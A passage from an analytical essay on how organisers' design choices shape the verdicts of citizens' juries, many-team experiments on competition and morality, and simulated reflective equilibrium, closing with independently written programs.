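The juries agreed less about consent. The number who wanted patients to be able to opt out rose from 8 to 14 in the first jury but fell from 12 to 10 in the second. Only one member of the first jury ended up wanting the body to create records solely for patients who opted in, compared with five members of the second. Randomly dividing the same 34 final opinions into two groups would produce a gap at least that wide about 17% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

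The same organisers ran both juries, so the second jury's greater caution must have come from the jurors, from how their discussions happened to go, or from small differences in how the staff carried out the programme. If a different team had run the second jury, an investigator might have mistakenly blamed the organisers for the difference.

The juries all heard the same witnesses and saw the same slides, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The sponsors, research bodies with an interest in using health records, could influence the question but not the rest of the process. The organisers had three outsiders review the materials for bias, and acknowledged that they could reduce bias but not eliminate it. However, nearly all the jurors supported creating the records before they heard any witnesses, so the presentations can't have produced most of that support.

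The first jury also showed that the form of a question can matter. The facilitators split the main question into parts before asking it whole. Eight of the seventeen jurors voted no when asked separately whether patients should have any say. When the jury voted on the full list of options, only two jurors chose the one that gave patients no say. If the separate votes had been binding, as in the fish example, one juror switching to no would have committed the jury to giving patients no say, even though hardly anyone chose that from the full list.

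In November 2016, Connected Health Cities held another pair of juries on health data, with 18 people in Manchester and, a week later, 18 in York (Connected Health Cities, 2017). Both groups followed the same four-day process. This design tests whether a conclusion holds in a different region, but like the January pair it can't show what other organisers would have done.

### What a better comparison would need

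To measure the organisers' influence, researchers would have to vary the organisers while drawing participants from the same population. They could recruit 120 volunteers from one region and randomly assign them to four teams, each running two panels of 15. All the panels would answer the same question, but the teams would share no plans, materials, staff or tools. Each team would choose its own experts, reading list and schedule.

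Each team runs a second panel to show how much its results vary by chance. Suppose the question is whether farming fish is wrong. If 40% and 47% of the members of one team's panels say it is, and 80% and 87% of another's do, the design probably matters. Smaller gaps between teams would be hard to interpret. With opinion evenly divided and 30 people per team, two teams would typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance, so only a gap of 25 points or more would stand out, even before allowing for panel members' influence on one another.

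Whoever writes the question may slant it, and that slant would affect every team's panels. The researchers could ask people with opposed views to agree on the wording, or give half of each team's panels a second version. They should also record each participant's opinion before the first session, because assigning 120 people by lottery can easily leave one team with more vegetarians than another.

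The researchers should recruit organisers from different traditions, because assigning people to teams at random doesn't make the teams diverse. They should include some organisers who dislike consensus and would have participants argue assigned sides.

British Columbia's assembly cost $5.5 million, so eight on that scale would cost $44 million. Three-day juries would be far cheaper, but we would learn less from them about reflection that lasts for months. The savings could pay for more teams, which would help because four teams would give only a small sample of the ways sensible people might design the same environment.

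## Forty-five experiments on one moral question

Experimental economists have run a test with far more than four teams, although they studied moral behaviour rather than moral reflection. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs, so any differences in the results beyond chance came from the designs. Nobody could infer this from the three citizens' assemblies.

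### What the teams built

Adam Smith argued that markets civilise people, while Karl Marx expected them to encourage dishonesty. In an influential experiment, people were less likely to give up money to save a mouse's life when competing in a market than when deciding alone. Follow-up studies with other designs gave mixed results. Huber and colleagues wanted to know how much of this kind of disagreement comes from differences in experimental design.

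Ninety-five teams submitted a design. The coordinators drew 50 by lot, and 45 of those ended up in the experiment. Each design had to compare people who competed with people who didn't. It also had to run online in fifteen minutes or less, pay real money and deceive nobody. Within these rules, each team decided for itself what counted as competition and what counted as moral behaviour. Three of the designs worked like this:

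- People solve puzzles for five minutes and report their own scores, so they can cheat. Everyone earns 10p per reported answer, and those in the competition earn another 70p if they report more than a rival.
- People move sliders to the middle of a line. In the competition, the best of 25 players wins £10. Everyone then decides how much of 50p to give to charity.
- Groups of four turn words into numbers, and those in the competition receive symbolic medals according to their rank. Each member can then pay a small amount to raise or lower the others' earnings.

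A critic could say these designs test different questions. Lying to win 70p is quite different from giving less to charity after losing a slider contest. Huber and colleagues reply that researchers routinely draw equally broad conclusions from a single design. The mouse experiment, for example, was presented as a test of whether markets erode moral values, rather than whether they make people more willing to let a mouse die. This is a fair reply to other researchers, but the critic is right that a narrower question might have produced more agreement.

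The coordinators registered every team's analysis before collecting any data and published all 45 results. The spread between designs therefore can't be due to teams hiding results they disliked.

### The average and the spread

Huber and colleagues report each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. A negative number here means competition made people behave less morally.

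When the coordinators analysed all the data the same way, the average effect was −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. Seven of the 45 designs showed a significant negative effect at the 5% level, two showed a significant positive effect, and 36 showed neither. Someone who had run only one of these experiments would most likely have got an inconclusive result, and might have concluded that competition improves moral behaviour.

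Some of this variation is chance, because each design had only about 400 participants. To separate chance from the influence of the design, Huber and colleagues used a standard model for combining studies, in which the result of design *i* is

*yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ*

Here *μ* is the average true effect across all designs of this sort, *uᵢ* is how far design *i*'s true effect lies from that average, and *eᵢ* is sampling error, the chance variation due to who happened to take part. Recruiting more people for a design shrinks *eᵢ* but doesn't change *uᵢ*. The standard deviation of *uᵢ* across designs is τ (tau). If τ is above zero, the true effects vary between designs, which is called design heterogeneity.

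The estimate of τ was 0.169, about twice the average effect, and the typical sampling error was 0.108. So the choice of design added more uncertainty than the choice of participants, and the usual margins of error don't include the uncertainty from design.

Another common measure, *I²*, is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between designs. If σ is the typical sampling error, *I²* = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Huber and colleagues estimate it at 72.8%, and putting their rounded averages into the formula gives about 71%.

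*I²* depends on how many people took part, even if the differences between designs stay the same. With four times as many participants in each design, σ would halve and *I²* would rise to about 91%. With a quarter as many, *I²* would fall to about 38%. Organisers who wanted to report little design influence could therefore get a low *I²* by running small panels, so they should publish τ as well.

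### What another team would have found

The model also allows a rough forecast for a 46th design. If true effects follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a new design's true effect would fall between about −0.42 and 0.25 in 95% of cases, almost the same range that Huber and colleagues give. Their estimates also imply, though they don't report it, that a new design would have roughly a 31% chance of a true effect in the opposite direction to the average. Recruiting more participants would not reduce that chance.

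That 31% is uncertain. The chance would be about 20% if the average effect were −0.144, one end of its confidence interval, and about 44% if it were −0.027, the other end.

The bell shape is also an assumption, and Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) warns that models which make it can mislead when true effects follow some other pattern. Suppose about a fifth of designs have a true effect of −0.42 and the rest have none. The average and spread would match Huber and colleagues' estimates, but no design would have a positive true effect. The two significant positive results don't rule this out. If competition had no effect in any design, about one of the 45 would still have given a significant positive result by chance. But one of the two was strong enough that chance would produce such a result only about one time in ten. So there is good evidence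 that effect sizes differed between designs, but only modest evidence that some effects were positive.

Dividing the 18,123 participants among 45 designs gave an estimate of the average result across designs with a standard error of about 0.03. If everyone had taken part in a single design, the standard error would have been about 0.17. Sampling error would have been tiny, but the choice of design could still have put the result far from the average.

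Four designs are too few to detect an effect this small. Variation between designs alone would contribute τ/√4, or about 0.085, to the standard error, which is as large as the average effect. Under the same assumptions, researchers would need about 43 designs of 400 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect.

### Fifteen teams and five questions

An earlier project provides stronger evidence that a study's design can reverse its result. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) gave 15 teams five research questions, mostly about moral judgment, without telling them what earlier unpublished studies had found. Up to 13 teams designed a test of each question, and about 7,500 participants were randomly assigned to versions of each test. On four of the five questions, at least one design produced a significant effect in one direction and another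 produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Landy and colleagues then repeated the whole project with about 7,500 new people. On three of the five questions, different designs again gave significant results in opposite directions. Across the 64 designs, the first and second results had a correlation of 0.92. Part of that correlation arises because some hypotheses did better than others in most designs. But designs that disagreed the first time usually disagreed in much the same way the second time, so chance can't be the main explanation for their disagreement.

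Running an environment again may not be enough to check it, because the same materials can keep producing a result that other designs don't support. When Landy and colleagues combined the two samples and looked only at the original materials, all five original findings appeared again. But three of the five had no convincing support across the full set of designs. One of those three was that people agreed they had automatic prejudices they didn't endorse. Landy and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "sometimes" and "at times" made the original statements easier to agree with.

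Designers needn't intend any of this. Landy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that researchers who think moral judgment is intuitive tend to test it with short, emotional stories, while those who think it depends on reasoning use complicated cases that make people deliberate. Each group's method seems sensible to its members and favours their theory. The designers of a protected environment also have theories about how people ought to think, and these could influence their choice of materials in the same way.

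The table's first four rows use estimates from the first round of Landy and colleagues' project, and the last row comes from Huber and colleagues. The final column is calculated assuming a normal distribution. The table leaves out a fifth question, on moral outlook and happiness, because Landy and colleagues measured it as a correlation.

| Question | Average effect (*d*) | τ | Chance that a new design's true effect has the opposite sign |
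|---|---|---|---|
| Do extreme first offers in a negotiation reduce trust? | 1.04 | 0.78 | 9% |
| Do people praise someone who keeps working without needing the money? | 0.33 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Do people object to doping more because the league bans it than because the law does? | 0.07 | 0.20 | 36% |
| Do people say that they have automatic prejudices? | 0.07 | 0.53 | 45% |
| Does competition make people behave less morally? | −0.086 | 0.17 | 31% |

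Results varied most between designs on the negotiation question, but a new team would be least likely to reverse the result there because the average effect was so large. Likewise, a verdict that nearly everyone reached could stay the same even if the design had a lot of influence. If 90% of participants in a typical environment condemned fish farming, designs could differ by 20 percentage points and large majorities would still condemn it.

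### Whether good designs agree

Before collecting data, Huber and colleagues asked each team to rate ten of the other teams' designs from 0 to 10 on how informative they were. The ratings explained almost none of the variation in results, so counting only the highly rated designs would probably not remove the differences.

Comparing the better-rated and worse-rated halves of the designs gives the optimists some support. The evidence that designs differed met the project's strict standard (a *p*-value below 0.005) in the worse half but only the ordinary one (below 0.05) in the better half, which could mean that good designs agree more. But each half contains only about 22 designs, and evidence can miss a strict threshold in one half even when the halves don't really differ. The average negative effect was also detectable only in the worse half, so choosing the better designs would not have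 given a clearer answer.

Landy and colleagues had outside scientists rate the designs. Removing the 18 that scored below 5 out of 10 hardly changed the results. No team produced consistently larger effects than the others across the five questions, so hiring the most talented designers would not have removed the differences.

This is discouraging for the earlier proposal that people with opposed moral views should approve an environment before anyone knows what conclusions participants will reach in it. Approval can keep out indoctrination and incompetence, but Huber and colleagues' 45 designs had all passed a screening, and their results still differed. An approved environment therefore still needs to be compared with other approved ones.

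Some of the variation came from uneven dropout, which organisers could look for. In four designs, the dropout rate differed noticeably between the competing group and the other group, which can make the two groups less alike. These designs accounted for about 17% of the variation in true effects, and without them τ fell from 0.169 to 0.153. A protected environment that lasts a month will probably lose more people than a fifteen-minute experiment, so its organisers should record who leaves and what they thought on the first day.

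Identifying which design choices caused the rest is much harder. Huber and colleagues sorted the designs by the kind of moral behaviour they measured, whether winners earned money, and whether behaving badly helped people win. Together these features explained 6.4% of the variation. They compare this with a simulation in which 23 choices about data analysis fully determined every result. Statistical models using all 23 choices still explained at most 16% of the variation, because the effect of one choice depended on the others.

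Many separately designed versions can therefore show that design matters without showing which choice is responsible. To find that out, an investigator has to change one part of the design at a time, as the Deliberative Polls did in New Haven. But single changes can miss effects that appear only in combination. A persuasive expert and a tight schedule might each be harmless alone, but together they might leave participants no time to question what the expert told them.

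Outsiders can sometimes predict which result a design will favour before anyone runs it. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to predict results from the materials alone, and their average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the actual effects. Much of that correlation came from recognising which hypotheses would do well, but the scientists also did better than chance at predicting how results would differ between designs for the same question.

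Organisers of a protected environment could copy this by showing outsiders the plans for several versions and asking them to forecast the verdict participants will reach in each. If the outsiders expect participants to condemn fish farming in every version, they may simply have a good idea of what informed people think. If they correctly expect participants to condemn it in one version and accept it in another, something in the plans is influencing the verdict, and the organisers can ask the outsiders what they noticed. Designers could use the forecasts to steer participants, so the organisers should keep the forecasts sealed until the plans are final.

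### What else researchers have tried

In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that randomly assigned people from one population to different designs testing the same hypothesis. They found only the two projects described here. The projects' estimates of τ ranged from 0.14 to 0.78, with a median of 0.23. Dreber and Johannesson worked on both projects and on the review, so no independent group has confirmed the pattern yet.

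The review also covers projects in which researchers repeated one design with different groups of people. The median τ for these was only 0.06, so changing the participants usually mattered less than changing the design. This makes it a little more plausible that staff and procedures, not just local opinion, made British Columbia's assembly differ from Ontario's. But many of the repeated experiments used university students from Western countries, who may be more alike than two provinces' voters, and many of the effects they tested were close to zero everywhere.

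Holzmeister and colleagues also calculate how much design differences should lower confidence in a single result. Suppose that 30% of the hypotheses researchers test are true, and that a study has a 90% chance of detecting a true one. A significant result would then be right about 89% of the time if designs, populations and analyses made no difference, but about 49% of the time if they doubled the standard error. In the competition experiments, design alone nearly doubled the standard error.

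They also warn about "design hacking", much the same practice Yudkowsky called gerrymandering. If each design had a 31% chance of showing that competition improves behaviour, someone who tried three would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one that did.

Later work has mostly varied things other than study design. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers reanalysed the original data behind each of 100 claims, one per published study. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result in Cohen's *d*. The data and study designs were already fixed, so the differences came from analysis alone. Organisers of a protected environment also have to turn what participants say into a verdict, and should choose the method for doing so beforehand.

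*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes large field experiments that test many treatments at once. Researchers run them to learn which treatments change behaviour best, whereas a many-design study tests whether separate teams get the same answer to one question. A researcher's web page, *Contribution to Crowd-Sourced Resarch Projects*, lists a project called #ManyDesignsCarbon but gives no results. The published evidence on design heterogeneity therefore still seems to come from only six questions.

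### How many environments

The comparison between teams outlined after the discussion of citizens' assemblies could borrow a step from Huber and colleagues. Coordinators would invite teams to submit plans for a protected environment, then choose by lot which of the acceptable plans to build, so that they couldn't favour plans they liked. At the end, all participants would answer the same identically worded question, such as whether farming fish is wrong.

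A shared final question also avoids a weakness in the competition experiments. Because every team measured moral behaviour in its own way, Huber and colleagues had to convert the results to Cohen's *d*, which depends on how widely individual answers vary. *Under my umbrella* shows that, with rating scales, this conversion can make designs look more or less different than they are. If every build reports the percentage of participants who condemn fish farming, τ measures design influence directly, as the typical difference in percentage points between a build's true result and the average.

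The number of builds needed depends on what the coordinators want to know. If results vary between builds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each build has enough participants that chance has little effect on its result, a normal model gives these 95% margins.

| Builds | Margin on the average of all builds | Margin on the result of one more build | Plausible range for the true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
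| 4 | ±16 points | ±36 points | 6 to 37 points |
| 8 | ±8 points | ±25 points | 7 to 20 points |
| 16 | ±5 points | ±22 points | 7 to 15 points |
| 45 | ±3 points | ±20 points | 8 to 13 points |

Four builds would be enough to detect an enormous design influence, but not to show that the influence was small. Eight to sixteen would give a useful estimate. Beyond that, extra builds mainly make the estimate of the average more precise. They hardly improve the forecast for the next build, because adding builds doesn't reduce the real differences between environments.

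Suppose eight builds produce an average of 58% condemning fish farming, with the same spread of 10 points. Allowing for the small number of builds, another reasonable environment would have about a 24% chance of producing the opposite majority. An honest report would give that figure along with the verdict. If the average were 80%, the chance would be about 1%, and critics would have much less reason to blame the design.

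Small panels make design influence harder to detect. If opinion is evenly divided and each build has 30 people, chance alone would spread the results by about 9 points, so an observed spread of 10 points would be little evidence of design influence. Recruiting more people for each build would reduce the effect of chance, but coordinators who care most about the average should add builds instead. If the true spread between builds is 10 points, four builds of 240 people each would estimate the average with a standard error of about 5 points. Using the same 960 people in 32 builds of 30 would reduce the standard error to about 2.4 points, but it would require 32 competent teams, which may be harder to find than the participants.

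### From fifteen minutes to a month

These projects are an uncertain guide to long reflection. Huber and colleagues limited each experiment to fifteen minutes, and Landy and colleagues limited theirs to five. Designers of a month-long reflection have many more choices to make, and Landy and colleagues expect longer and more complicated studies to vary more. But participants with a month to think can ask for a missing study, consult each other and return to a question they answered badly, which might make the conclusions reached in different environments more alike. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so coordinators shouldn't assume that τ for moral verdicts will resemble τ for brief experiments.

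The experiments in the competition project also measured behaviour rather than moral conclusions. Each result was a difference between two groups, and nobody asked the participants whether competition is bad for people's morals. Exaggerating a puzzle score for 70p is not the same as concluding that lying is acceptable. People's considered moral views may be more consistent than what they do for small sums online. They may also be less consistent, because a considered view depends on more of what the designers provide.

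A precise average can still be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the environments share, just as it wouldn't remove a slant common to all eight Texas polls. If a moral question has no correct answer, the average only describes what reasonable environments tend to produce. It may also be incoherent as a position, as the majorities in the fish example show.

The average also depends on which teams apply to build the protected environments. Of the 86 researchers behind the competition experiments, about three-quarters worked in Europe, and the largest group had doctorates in economics. If most of the teams that apply share an outlook, adding more teams like them will make the average look more certain without reducing that outlook's influence on it. Reserving places for teams from other traditions would help, although teams that work independently may still make the same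 mistakes.

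## Simulated reflection from different starting views

Few organisers could afford to run sixteen month-long environments, but a computer can simulate thousands of simplified thinkers going through the same process. It can also send the same thinker through a second procedure as if the first had never happened, which is impossible with people. Philosophers have used such simulations mainly to ask whether people who start with different moral views would end up agreeing.

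### Adjusting judgments and principles

The process they simulate is reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a person who starts with her existing views on a subject and moves back and forth between them and a few principles. Her judgments can be general as well as about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls, who named the method, as saying that people have considered judgments at all levels of generality.

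Critics complained that this was too vague to assess, so *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned it into a computer model. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and specifies which sentences imply which. A thinker's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She can stay silent on some sentences, and her commitments can contradict each other indirectly through what they imply, but she can't accept both a sentence and its direct denial. Her *theory* is a set of principles from the same list, and these principles can't contradict each other even indirectly.

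The model gives her position three scores between 0 and 1. Each score is 1 − *x*², where *x* measures a shortfall.

| Score | What it rewards | *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A theory that implies what she accepts and nothing else | (conflicts + commitments the theory doesn't imply + 0.3 × implications she hasn't accepted) ÷ sentences in the list |
| Systematicity | Few principles that imply a lot | (principles − 1) ÷ sentences the theory implies |
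| Faithfulness | Staying close to where she started | (initial commitments she has denied or dropped) ÷ sentences in the list |

The total is a weighted average of the three scores, and the modeller chooses the weights. The process then runs as follows.

1. The thinker keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory with the highest total.
2. She keeps that theory fixed and adopts the commitments with the highest total.
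3. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for best, she keeps her present one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops, because no step lowers the total and the number of positions is finite. It can stop before reaching the best possible total, however. They call a position a "full" equilibrium only if it has the best possible total and its theory implies exactly what the thinker accepts.

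### One thinker, two sets of weights

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives an example with four sentences, based on the trolley problem. Suppose Ann starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley in Switch, and nobody may shove the man in Push. The fourth sentence is a general principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies her first and third judgments and contradicts the second.

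She could adopt the general principle as her whole theory. It conflicts with one judgment and adds one sentence she hasn't accepted, so *x* for account is 1.3 ÷ 4, and the score is 0.894. Or she could treat her three judgments as three principles, which fit almost perfectly but are less systematic. The table compares these theories under Freivogel's weights (0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity, 0.10 for faithfulness) and under a second set that gives faithfulness more weight (0.55, 0.05, 0.40).

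| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total, Freivogel's weights | Total, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general principle | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| Her three judgments | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 | 0.984 |

Under Freivogel's weights, Ann adopts the general principle. In the next step she gives up her judgment about Switch, because the gain in fit outweighs the loss of faithfulness, after which nothing changes. She concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Under the second set of weights, she keeps her three judgments, rejects the general principle and still thinks the bystander may divert the trolley. Both end points are full equilibria. With the weight on account held at 0.55, her verdict on Switch changes when the weight on systematicity passes 0.22.

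Nothing about Ann differs between the two runs, so this is a small example of design influence. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights should come from the method, the topic or the person reflecting. In a protected environment, a facilitator who keeps asking participants to find a simpler principle is raising the weight on systematicity, probably without realizing it.

If Ben starts by permitting all three acts, the model with Freivogel's weights leaves him permitting only one and having no opinion on the other two. Random tie-breaking decides which one he keeps. This happens because a theory with a single principle gets a perfect systematicity score however little it implies. No sensible person would abandon two convictions for that reason. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) discuss shortcomings of this score and compare alternatives in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*.

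### How often simulated thinkers agree

Freivogel was answering critics such as Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who argue that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify a belief because people with different starting views can reach different conclusions. He generated 13,000 random patterns of implication among seven sentences that had no content, and simulated reflection from two random starting positions for each pattern. Just over half the runs reached a full equilibrium. He counted only those and measured agreement in three ways.

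- *Identical results.* Among pairs in which each thinker had exactly one possible end point, 27% ended in the same place.
- *Compatibility.* Two positions are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Most pairs that began compatible stayed so, but 17% became incompatible.
- *Similarity.* This compares positions sentence by sentence, and a contradiction counts twice as much as a sentence on which only one thinker has a view. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

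Even a single starting position led to more than one full equilibrium in 23% of the cases that reached any.

Freivogel also tried every possible starting position in 30 of these patterns. Typically, about 870 starting positions reached a full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different end points. This is a good answer to critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. But in all 30 patterns, every sentence appeared in some end point and its denial in another, so no claim was accepted from every starting position.

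The weights had a large effect on agreement.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with identical results | Compatible pairs, before and after | Typical number of end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 16 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% to 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% to 31% | 22 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% to 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 55 |

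The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because different pairs reached full equilibrium under different weights. Still, Freivogel is probably right that systematicity drives much of the agreement, since it leaves thinkers fewer theories to choose from. Whether agreement of this kind is good depends on why anyone should want a simple moral theory, which Carlsmith's argument left unsettled. Freivogel and Cacean later compared four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depended so much on the set-up, including the weights and the number of sentences, that they couldn't draw any general conclusion about how well any version performs.

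### A model in which order matters

In Freivogel's simulations, a thinker sees every sentence at once and can revise anything at each step. Apart from random tie-breaking, the order in which considerations are presented can't affect the result. The simulations therefore leave out the schedule of presentation, one of the main things designers control.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model ten thinkers who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Suppose two thinkers share the principle "YYYN, or anything one feature away" and then meet NYYY, which both feel they should accept although it differs in two features. One changes her central case to NYYN, and the other changes hers to YYYY. The changes are equally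 small, and both principles now cover NYYY. However, each principle covers five cases, and they have only two in common.

A thinker can also ignore the intuition, postpone the case or loosen the limit. Baumgaertner and Lassiter guaranteed that each thinker would reach an equilibrium individually, but all ten seldom reached the same one. They were more likely to agree if they started with the same principle, intuitions and order of cases, but even then they could diverge.

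Real people might do better than the simulated thinkers, although Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that they would not, because the model was simplified in ways that favour success. Under one simplification, thinkers cannot reopen a case they have classified. This helps each thinker finish but may make it harder for several to agree, since an early accident constrains every later decision, much as Monday's vote did in the fish example. The simulated thinkers also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation produces much of the agreement found in real communities. A protected environment could test both points by letting some randomly chosen groups reopen earlier decisions.

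### Two kinds of convergence

Both sets of simulations mainly test whether different people converge within one procedure. Design influence depends on whether the same people would reach the same conclusions under different procedures. People could converge fully in one of these ways and not at all in the other.

If participants who arrived with opposed views on fish farming all leave condemning it, the designers may still have determined that conclusion. Effective indoctrination would also bring everyone to the same view, and different indoctrination would bring the same people to the opposite one. A procedure strong enough to overcome every starting view may be strong enough to produce whichever verdict its designers built into it. By contrast, if thirty participants disagree about fish farming and each would keep the same opinion in any reasonable environment, the designers have had no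 influence on what they think, even though the participants never agree.

If people with very different starting views reach the same verdict within one procedure, the designers' choice of participants probably had little effect on that verdict.

Ann's case is a small test of convergence across procedures, in which the same starting view led to different conclusions. Freivogel reports how often different starting views ended together under each set of weights, but not how often one starting view ended in the same place under all of them. His code and data are public, so someone could calculate this. The result would apply to sentences without content and wouldn't predict what people do, but it could show which kinds of question are most sensitive to the weights, for instance those where a firmly held judgment conflicts with a simple principle.

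### What counts as agreement

Suppose two environments have both considered fish farming. Their verdicts could agree in several ways, listed here from the most demanding to the least.

| Criterion | Example | What it would license |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict and reasons | Both condemn fish farming because fish suffer | Acting on the verdict and applying the reasons to new cases, such as shrimp |
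| Same verdict | Both condemn it, one for the suffering and one for the pollution | Acting on this question only, since a clean farm would divide them |
| Same ranking | Both think farming salmon is worse than farming mussels, but only one thinks that farming salmon is wrong | Replacing the worse practice with the better one |
| Overlapping sets of acceptable verdicts | One would accept a ban or compulsory stunning before slaughter, the other stunning or no change | Requiring stunning as a compromise, without claiming that it is the right answer |
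| Shared rejections | Both rule out skinning fish alive | Forbidding that practice, and nothing more |

The order is rough. Environments can share a rejection without having any acceptable option in common, or the reverse.

Loose criteria are easier to satisfy by chance. If two environments each accept five of ten policies at random, there is a 99.6% chance that they will share at least one. With eight environments, the chance that all eight accept the same policy is below 4%, so an overlap among many environments is much stronger evidence than an overlap between two. A lack of opinion can also be mistaken for agreement. A thinker like Ben, who stops having opinions, becomes compatible with more people without coming to agree with any of them. Organisers should therefore count a verdict as shared only if both groups answered the question.

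### Fixing the standard in advance

People who choose the criterion after seeing the results can usually find one that supports their view. Freivogel's three measures come from the same runs, but a critic of reflective equilibrium could cite the 27% and a defender could cite the rise in similarity. He notes that the critics have never said how much agreement would be enough.

The same problem arises with percentages. Suppose 56% of participants in one environment condemn fish farming and 74% do in another. The two results agree if the standard is having the same majority view, but not if it is a gap of no more than 10 points. Results of 46% and 54% agree by the second standard but not the first. If nobody fixes the standard in advance, an organiser can declare convergence in both cases and a hostile critic can deny it in both.

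The tolerance should depend on the decision. If a law would pass with any majority, the difference between 48% and 52% support changes the outcome, while the difference between 60% and 80% does not. The tolerance should also be wider than the gaps that chance often produces, so 10 points would be too narrow for the panels of 30 discussed earlier.

Partial convergence will probably be the usual result. For example, eight builds might all conclude that farms must stun fish before killing them, but split five to three on whether farming fish is wrong. If the organisers had registered the stunning question separately, they could recommend compulsory stunning and report the larger question as unsettled. They should also look at what the three dissenting builds have in common. If all three considered the particular case before the general premises, the schedule is an obvious possible cause of the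 split, and a new experiment could test this by varying only the schedule.

If the verdict fails the standard they set, they can still describe any looser agreement they notice. But because they went looking for that agreement, they should test it in new builds before anyone relies on it.

### Whether reflection should converge

Some philosophers have hoped for much more convergence. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral traditions support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. He also hoped that people who knew the facts and thought carefully, free of distorting influences, would reach similar moral beliefs. Michael Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994) depends on convergence. He analysed moral reasons in terms of what everyone would want if they were fully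 rational, so if fully rational people wanted different things, there would be no such reasons. Smith was encouraged by the agreement that moral argument had already produced.

Sceptics reply that rationality requires too little to produce agreement. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer, and it is hard to say what mistake in reasoning this Caligula has made. Smith could add requirements to full rationality, such as a concern for unified and well-supported desires, but the more he adds, the more the agreement comes from his definition. A modeller who raises the weight on systematicity gets more agreement in much the same way.

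In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also doubt that people's moral views would converge, even with superintelligent advisers. They accept that people now agree on the value of health and wealth, but point out that these are useful on almost any moral view. Agreement could break down once people have enough of them and must decide what to do with the rest. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close only because they haven't had much chance to diverge.

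Forethought thinks that if there are objective moral truths, they might look so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there aren't, it sees no reason for different people's reflection to end in exactly the same place. It calls choices like the one Carlsmith raised, about how much to give up for a simpler theory, "free parameters". Freivogel's weights are an example, and Ann shows that one of them can be enough to reverse a verdict.

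Their argument is convincing against the hope they were assessing, that everyone will agree on the best possible future. It is less convincing against the modest agreement a protected environment needs. Two people may disagree about which experiences are most valuable and still both conclude that nobody should skin fish alive. The comparison with walkers also assumes that nothing pulls them back together. In Freivogel's simulations, something did pull the thinkers together, and their average similarity rose, but they could never come up with a new idea that might have led them apart.

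MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining among people who still disagree. A group that wants a familiar kind of utopia could have the Milky Way, and a group that wants as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. Similarly, two groups divided over fish farming might agree to end it near one town in return for allowing it near another. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could spoil such deals, because anyone prepared to mistreat animals has leverage over people who care about them. The terms would also depend on how much power each side had, so a successful bargain wouldn't be evidence that either group's environment was free of its designers' influence.

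## When agreement is evidence: independently written programs and language models

Several environments may agree as closely as their organisers required in advance and still all be wrong for the same reason. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program. They could study it more easily than anyone can with moral verdicts, because they knew what the programs should have produced.

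### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers sometimes protect against faulty software by having several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the teams make different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

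Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. They gave students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Nine programs from Virginia and eighteen from California passed an acceptance test of 200 cases.

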